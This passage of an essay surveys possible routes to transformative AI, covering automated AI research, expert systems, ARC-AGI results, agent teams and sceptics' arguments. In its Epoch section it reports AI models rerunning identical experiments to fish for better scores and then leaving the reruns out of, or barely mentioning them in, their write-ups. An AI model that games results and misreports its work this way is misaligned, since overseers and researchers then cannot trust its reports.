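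Epoch AI directly tested whether models could invent something like Muon. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked for a new way to improve a model after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with a recent one developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

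GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. Sol's figure would be 35 per cent if we generously ignored how much its method slowed training, but the method also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out entirely.

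Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still did not match its result. Owen and Bye infer that coming up with an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. The test covered only one invention, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere reached a similar conclusion after giving agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. When their own automated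 reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but such bias would not explain the unspent budget.

These results look odd beside the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis the same autumn, but the models and the feedback were both different. Lean can check definitively whether a proof is correct, while a training experiment takes hours and produces a noisy number that a model can misread or exploit.

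Inside the companies, agents mostly do smaller pieces of research that people define for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at launching them (35 per cent) or writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

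OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. The sample is small and relies on memory, but it is the most direct evidence available on whether AI is starting to supply ideas as well as labour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

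Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up its research. Its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human work. The same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who helps to lead the lab, went further in an interview published on 29 November, saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

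The October figures do not rule this out. The lab's index of Gemini's abilities, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, but a 30 per cent increase would matter a great deal if real, and a few months of data are too few to tell whether it is. AI assistance might also be needed just to keep progress steady as improvements become harder to find. However, Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing, and Kavukcuoglu's remark came without comparable measurements.

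### A separate route or a way to find one

If a route is defined by where a system's abilities come from, rerunning evolution from scratch would clearly be a separate route, because the search would produce all of the system's abilities, including the ability to learn. This would take more computing power than anyone can buy, and no one is seriously trying it.

The searches that work today start from language models, so their ability comes mainly from text prediction and machine-checked rewards. They usually find improvements to an existing route, such as faster training code or a better reinforcement learning rule. A system built with that rule would still get its abilities from experience. Automated search is therefore best understood as a way of using one route to improve that same route or find the next one. A language model might discover the continual-learning algorithm that Sutton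 wants, or the brain-like one that Byrnes expects, even if language models could never become transformative by themselves.

This would produce the rapid progress in Cotra's scenario only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI training takes a year, and that each further doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would then take about four and a half years. If each doubling instead took 20 per cent longer than the one before, ten would take about 26 years. The measurements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too recent and too rough to show which case is more accurate.

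Limited computing power could also slow the search, because a language model can propose ideas much faster than anyone can test them. Playtech reports that Google DeepMind's Dream-RSI tries to reduce the number of tests by building simulators from records of past searches and using them to compare thousands of search strategies. Developers can also test ideas on small models, as the speedrun does. That worked for Muon, but an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and these tests would miss ideas that help only large models.

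A search that starts from language models may also stay close to the ideas in their training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If those few decisions include the changes of approach, people still have to do the hardest part of finding a new route.

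## Hand-written knowledge and systems of many small models

The two remaining alternatives in Cotra's footnote, hand-programming and chains of small specialised models, rely much more on human design. Hand-programming, the older of the two, dominated AI research in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Expert systems and Cyc

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program applies the rules to each case. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, had about 500 rules for diagnosing bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. If one rule supported a diagnosis with certainty a and another with certainty b, the combined certainty was

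a + b(1 − a),

so certainties of 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. In a 1979 evaluation on ten meningitis cases, outside specialists gave MYCIN's treatments an acceptability rating of 65 per cent. The ratings of five Stanford specialists ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent.

This success was hard to extend. The researchers got their rules by questioning doctors and, as Transformer notes, had to leave out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. Rules also went out of date. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure customers' orders, had thousands of rules, and its maintainers changed about half of them every year. Expert systems were also brittle, failing badly just outside their field. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to describe a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles.

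In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a logical language. He argued that programs fail outside their specialty because they lack background knowledge, such as the fact that cars don't catch diseases. He thought this knowledge was finite and that people could state it. He expected that once a program had enough of it, the program could learn the rest by reading ordinary text, and the expensive manual work would end.

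In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, it eventually held about 30 million, after roughly 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and still could not learn the rest by reading. One early mistake shows why the number kept growing. Cyc contained the facts that people have no electrical parts and that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. It classified Fred-while-shaving as an object with electrical parts and produced a question about whether he was still a person. Somebody then had to write a rule about holding things, and that rule would have its own exceptions.

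Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from text. Lenat was therefore partly right that people can put common sense into words, but they had mostly done so indirectly, across billions of pages, and extracting it through training took far less effort than having programmers write it as rules.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton generalised from failures like this in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the program loses to a method that makes better use of growing computing power, usually through search or learning. This happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, while human knowledge of a problem grows slowly. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

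The lesson generalises from a few fields, most of which had plentiful data or an exact simulator. It also concerns the long run, so it can't show that hand-built knowledge will lose in a particular field by a particular date. And the winning programs contained a lot of human design. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second but scored them with a formula that people had largely written by hand. People also designed the transformer. The history is good evidence against writing down a system's knowledge fact by fact, but much weaker evidence against giving a learning system a hand-written tool, such as the proof checker Lean.

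### Networks combined with rules

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or search. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in *Nature* in 2024, is one of the clearest successes. Its hand-written symbolic engine starts from the facts in a geometry problem and derives everything that follows by known rules. If that doesn't solve the problem, a small neural language model suggests something to add to the diagram.

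Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine can't prove this from the triangle alone. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the engine can conclude that the angles at B and C are equal.

To train the language model, the researchers generated random diagrams, let the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to what its proof needed. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed an extra point or line. On 30 olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written advice about what to draw, and 25 with the language model. The average gold medallist solved 25.9. The hand-written deduction rules were valuable, but the network chose constructions better than the hand-written advice did.

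This design soon lost its advantage, even in its own subject. In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They wrote their proofs, including one in geometry, in ordinary language.

Program synthesis applies the same division of labour to any rule that a short program can express. The system searches for a program that turns each example input into the right output. With 50 possible instructions, there are 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) ten-step programs, which is too many to try. If a network narrows each step to three likely instructions, only 3¹⁰ (59,049) programs remain.

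### The argument that networks can't form new abstractions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn associations between particular examples instead of general rules. In one of his experiments, a simple network was trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it output 1110. The part of the network that produced the last digit had only been trained to output 0, and what the network learned about the other digits did not affect that part. A person would see the rule "copy whatever is there". Marcus concludes that AI needs built-in machinery for rules that apply to any value. Transformers largely avoid this particular failure because they use the same parameters at every position. But this can also count in Marcus's favour, since people designed transformers to share parameters in this way.

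François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that deep learning fits smooth curves through its training data, which suits perception but not exact procedures such as counting or sorting. He thinks a system has to find a program for those procedures, so he favours program synthesis guided by a neural network.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, and that more data and parameters make it denser but always leave some holes. He thinks people invent concepts such as number and entropy by continually changing a mental graph of ideas, and that a model with fixed weights can't do this. His company reports that its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's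 writer and editor then got something similar from Claude Opus 4.8. Scientists had published on such structures for decades, so the example can't show whether either system invented anything.

### What the ARC-AGI results show

Chollet's tests are a fairer way to judge the argument because the rules are new. In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. A level's score is

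(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore earns 1 per cent.

When Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1 per cent. The models' mistakes that spring fitted the critics' argument well. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 found within six moves in one game that it could rotate a container and pour paint, but never worked out how to combine the two actions to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout.

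Scores then rose rapidly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses the developer's software to preserve the model's reasoning between moves.

| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
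|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The older tests are nearly solved too, with GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model also turned each unfamiliar game into logical rules and made up a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. The critics had thought networks could not do this well. When its reasoning was preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

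It is therefore hard to maintain that networks can't form abstractions they were never shown. But the test doesn't refute the weaker claim that they can't invent deep new concepts. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules that an ordinary person can work out in one sitting, whereas nobody could work out the concept of entropy that quickly. The score also counts only the actions a model takes in the game, not its practice on similar puzzles in training. By Chollet's own definition, that practice should count against it. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas.

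### Whether models that write code are already hybrids

A language model that writes a program, runs it and corrects it combines a network with exact symbolic computation. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 by itself, according to Chollet's remarks in Willison (2024). In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 43 per cent by having it write thousands of candidate programs per task.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists more recent systems that do this for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Sergey Rodionov's agent writes a Python program that simulates the game, checks the program, and uses it to plan moves. In July 2026 it scored 99.0 per cent on the public games for $400. The best model in the standard set-up scored below 8 per cent at the time, but on a different, hidden set of games.

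Marcus argued in 2025 that such systems vindicate the neurosymbolic approach. That fairly describes how they work, but if a route is defined by where a system's abilities come from, they belong with the learned systems, because the network writes the rules itself. Hand-written strategies still fail as expert systems did. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using software that people had tailored to one ARC-AGI-3 game, scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

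Running code is not always necessary either, since GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent with only its reasoning preserved. Purely symbolic programs have one clear advantage, their low cost. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without any neural network that solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. The network that won the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and combining it with this program raised the score to 31.53 per cent. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25 per cent. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

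### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI could be a large collection of services instead of a single general agent. He called this "Comprehensive AI Services". Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources. To develop a drug, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules, and a third predict which are toxic. The collection is comprehensive because it includes services that build new services. It could eventually do anything a general agent could, and improve itself, although no service would have goals beyond its own task.

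Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived a version of this idea in December 2025 under the name "patchwork AGI". In their version, general ability first appears in a network of agents that each lack it. They present this mainly as a possibility that safety researchers have neglected.

Small models take less computation to run. A network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a specialist with a billion parameters needs about a hundredth as much computation per token as a general model with 100 billion. Models with limited tasks are also easier to check. A tester can compare a toxicity predictor's output with laboratory results, but can't list everything a general agent might do. If a system is made of separate parts, people can also inspect what passes between them.

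The main objection to using many small models is that their tasks overlap. A model that reviews contracts and one that plans experiments both need to understand language, arithmetic and much of ordinary life, so each has to learn the same things separately. A general model learns them once. It can also save computation without being split into separate models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it learns which ones to use during training.

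General models have often beaten specialists. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI took a model specially trained for programming and added a hand-designed procedure for generating thousands of solutions and choosing which to submit. The model scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. OpenAI's later general model o3 scored about 396 on the same problems without the procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Specialists can also be very narrow. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters designed around the structure of that test. The network scored about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules.

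### Teams of agents against single models

Even if every part works, the parts still have to share information. A single agent has its whole history available, while an agent in a team gets only what the others put in their messages.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and total computing for each. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On planning in a crafting game, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. On web browsing, teams whose agents communicated directly scored 9.2 per cent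 higher than a single agent.

Errors spread most when agents worked separately and pooled their answers unchecked. This amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator reviewed the work first. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. That threshold is a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues' formula explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. However, the formula picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations they held back to test it.

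Teams of agents look better when they can use more tokens. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on its internal test of research questions. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. A 2026 study by Tran and Kiela, cited in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that with equal budgets, single agents did better on questions that require several linked facts. A team can still be worth the money if the answer is valuable, or if it is needed quickly, since the agents can work in parallel.

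These comparisons test coordination more than Drexler's proposal, because the team members were general language models. Replacing them with narrow specialists would take less computing power but probably make coordination harder, since each agent would understand less of what the others were doing. The most successful use of very limited agents so far is MAKER, the voting system for the Towers of Hanoi, but people already knew how to divide that puzzle into steps. In research, working out how to divide the work is often much of the problem, and the model that does it has to understand the whole project.

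## Arguments that none of these routes will suffice

Sceptics about transformative AI make three claims. The strongest is that no machine could ever do the work of human researchers. A more common one is that some machine could, but no current method will produce it. The weakest is that current methods would work, but only after a long time or at a price nobody will pay. People often confuse these claims, although the evidence for each is different. For example, a survey in which most researchers doubt current methods is not evidence that no machine could do researchers' work, because a researcher can doubt those methods and still expect somebody to find better ones.

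### Whether any machine could do it

In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, presented a proof that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation s with what somebody did in it, and she can use any learning method. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

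probability that A(s) is human-like ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε.

Here B is the set of all possible responses, Bₛ is the set of human-like responses to s, and ε is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a question are human-like, a program that picks replies at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better.

The proof connects Ingenia's task to a puzzle about strings of bits with yes-or-no labels. Either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver has to work out which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast solution to it would give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Ingenia's method would solve the puzzle quickly, because anyone could run it on the labelled strings and check whether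 the resulting program beat chance on new ones. If NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, then her method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to what the proof assumes about the data. The learning problem in the proof is hard because the labels can come from any process that a computer can run efficiently, including some that can't feasibly be learned from examples. If a cipher with a secret key produced the labels, a short program would predict them all, but nobody could find that program from the examples. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every such process. Human behaviour is much more structured than an arbitrary process of this kind. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no computer can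 learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable too. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, and if they use pen and paper, the written steps could go into the training data. An AI researcher also does not need to predict a cipher's output without the key, which no human can do either.

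Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. A learning system needs built-in assumptions that suit its subject, like those that image networks have for pictures, and nobody knows whether developers will find assumptions that suit all of human thought. A footnote in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) attributes a similar worry to Gil Kalai: an efficient program able to pass as human might exist but take exponential resources to find. Evolution did find brains, but through far more trial and error than any developer could carry out.

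An older argument relies on Gödel's theorem. As *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) recounts, J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic contains a statement that it cannot prove but that people can see to be true. He concluded that a mind must be more than a computer, since a computer is a formal system. But the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and people can't be sure that a system as complicated as their own mind is consistent. Research also rarely depends on recognizing such unprovable truths. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would probably fit inside an ordinary formal system.

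Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that no computer can reproduce what a brain does, though they do not claim that the mind is non-physical. They describe the brain and its surroundings as complex systems, which constantly exchange energy, evolve and have no fixed set of possible states. They reason that mathematics can describe such systems only in part and that a computer can only run mathematical models.

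The statistical part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability in each round. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is 0.949. After 100 rounds, average wealth is 131 times the starting sum, but a typical player has about half of 1 per cent of what they started with. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way. The usual guarantees of machine learning hold only if new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so a model that fits past data perfectly may still fail on future data.

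Landgrebe and Smith are right that no such guarantee exists, but people have no guarantee either. A scientist also learns from a limited past, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains respond well to new situations without preparation. To prove that a machine cannot do the same, they would have to show that brains do it in a way no program can approximate. They argue that a computer could not simulate the brain's physics because nobody could measure the state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a good objection to exact simulation, but an AI scientist might get results without simulating a brain, just as AlphaZero plays better Go than any person without modelling one.

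Landgrebe and Smith also make the testable prediction that machines will fail to cope with sequences absent from their training when tests use constantly renewed, unpublished material. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 and the new proofs of 2026 count against this. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that puzzles and mathematics belong to what they call logic systems, which equations can capture. That answer would preserve their argument for messier parts of life but concede a large part of science.

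### What researchers think of present methods

The best-known evidence of doubt about today's methods is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Seventy-six per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

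The result is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 per cent picked reasoning and 31 per cent picked robots and other embodied AI, so the AGI figure may also come from a self-selected part of the sample. The wording also leaves unclear what counts as a current approach. AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when large-scale training on machine-checked rewards was just becoming public, and a respondent who doubted that bigger chatbots would lead to AGI might have judged that kind of training differently. In another question, 61.8 per cent said that at least half of a system would have to use symbolic techniques to reach human-level reasoning. That view looks less plausible now that general language models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by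 reasoning in ordinary language.

Few researchers seem to go further and doubt that any machine could match humans. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI stresses how far robots have to go but finds no intrinsic obstacle to human-level performance. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers and found that 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither. The survey did not define AGI and was carried out in mid-2024, before the AAAI report appeared. Those who disagreed may still think AGI is possible.

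*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the survey's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expects it in 2050. AGI here means a system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question did not mention methods, so an expert who thinks language models are a dead end could still have given a high probability.

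### The missing ability

The usual argument against present methods is that a given route lacks some ability that research requires, and that enlarging the system will not supply it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the gaps that AAAI's panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds a possible "abstraction barrier", which would prevent a model trained on human concepts from forming new ones from raw data.

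Most of these abilities exist somewhere in a partial form, often in a different route from the one that lacks them:

| Ability | A system that lacks it | A partial version elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from little experience | AlphaGo Zero, which needed millions of games | EfficientZero, which learned Atari games in two hours of play |
| Lasting learning while in use | Language models with fixed parameters | Adapters and continual backpropagation |
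| Planning in layers, from broad steps to details | V-JEPA 2-AC, which relied on people for intermediate goals | Language models that write out and revise a plan |
| Concepts not taken from people | Models trained only to imitate human text | AlphaZero, which learned without human games |
| Judging research ideas before a trial | AI judges of research proposals | Agents that run the experiment and measure the result |

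The weakest premise in these arguments is that enlarging or extending a system will not give it the missing ability. In March 2026 critics had good reasons to think that language models could not work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but by November the best models solved most of ARC-AGI-3, a test built from such games. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that AI agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 20 to 77.3 per cent in a year, though the report still lists planning over many steps and learning from video among AI's weaknesses. Some gaps do last, but present failures are a poor guide to which ones will.

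Even specialists find it hard to say what AI agents lack. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a Princeton-led experiment in which agents tried to reproduce the research behind two unpublished AI papers. Twelve of the researchers running it recorded their expectations beforehand. Seven put the chance of full success at 30 per cent or less, and seven named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure. The agents did fail, but more because of their judgment than their creativity.

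If different routes have different gaps, developers could combine them. *Position* (2026) argues that systems of agents are a more promising route to AGI than a single scaled-up model, because the returns to scaling diminish. AlphaProof already combines text prediction, imitation of human proofs, machine-checked rewards and search, and none of these alone would have solved the same olympiad problems.

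A combination of routes still depends on its weakest part. Suppose a research project needs five abilities and a system manages each with 90 per cent reliability. If the failures are independent, it completes the project 59 per cent of the time. If one of the five is only 20 per cent reliable, that falls to 13 per cent, and perfecting the other four would raise it only to 20 per cent. Combining routes therefore helps only if one of them is good at what the others do badly. Candidates exist for learning in use and planning in layers. Judging an idea before trying it is harder, because the remedy in the table is to test the idea by experiment, and some experiments take years.

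The parts may also be difficult to join. Javed doubts that developers can add his and Sutton's learning algorithms to an existing language model. *From AGI to ASI* points out that researchers may not recognise a new approach until they see it at large scale, and that scaling it up would take a lot of money and engineering on hardware and software built for the old one. A good combination could therefore remain undiscovered for a while even if all its parts already exist.

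### Cotra's reasons for possible failure

Cotra gave three reasons her own baseline might fail. The model needed might be too large to afford, developers might be unable to produce enough hard and varied tasks, or they might run into optimisation difficulties. All three apply to any route that trains a large network.

Network size looks like less of a problem than it did in 2022. In another footnote, Cotra calculated that a network storing as much information as the brain's synapses, at one byte each, would fill the memory of about 1,000 of the leading chips of 2021. Large developers have far more than that and could run such a network, but training it would take much more computing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites data from Epoch showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows a hundredfold in just under four years.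 The larger model in the earlier scaling example needed 10,000 times the computing of the trillion-parameter one. At this rate, a developer with the same share of the world's chips could train it after nearly eight years. Limits on electricity, investment or chip supply could end the growth sooner, and the shortage of human text would remain.

The supply of tasks is now the most serious of the three problems. Models can write millions of practice problems in mathematics and programming, but long projects without a checkable answer are still scarce, and they take time as well as money. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its problems. If each attempt had been a month-long research project, 10,000 copies of the model working at once would have needed 44 years. A system that learns from research projects will have to learn much more from each one, or practise on shorter tasks,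 which will work only if the skill carries over to longer ones.

Optimisation difficulties arise when a network could represent a good solution but training fails to find it. Landgrebe and Smith make this point against people who cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will reach them. Developers have met several such problems, including training runs that collapse and abilities that worsen when a single run mixes too many subjects. So far they have worked around them, for example by training specialist models and then teaching one model to match them all. The main exception is continual learning, which no one has yet shown working reliably in a network of frontier size.

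### Institutions and the pace of change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI's effects on society, think the slowest step comes after a capable system exists. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products and from spreading those products through the economy. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose only when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, nearly 40 years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to adopt AI at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they still hold that the pace of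 AI's effects depends more on human and organisational change than on capability, although they now take the automation of AI research seriously.

This argument is strongest for work that needs permission or physical change. A drug that an AI designs in an afternoon still needs years of trials. The argument is weaker for the first stage of Cotra's scenario, because an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research the day it finishes training, without waiting for regulatory approval or rebuilding a factory. Institutions could therefore delay the benefits of a research explosion by decades without preventing rapid progress in software and mathematics. They would slow AI research only if governments restricted it or if companies, like the early factory owners, had to reorganise before the tools were much use.

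### How past predictions turned out

Both sides have made specific predictions that failed. These are some of the best known:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: within 20 years machines will do any work a man can do | Nothing close to this existed in 1985 |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979: a program that can beat anyone at chess will have general intelligence | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing else |
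| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | AI helps to read scans, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists |
| Elon Musk, 2019: Tesla will have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It had none that year |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022: no language model will learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table | ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year |

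Governments have been too optimistic as well. According to *Theory of Cognitive Relativity* (2018), Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project revived hopes of general AI in the 1980s but never met its goals, and it left the field with a reputation for empty promises.

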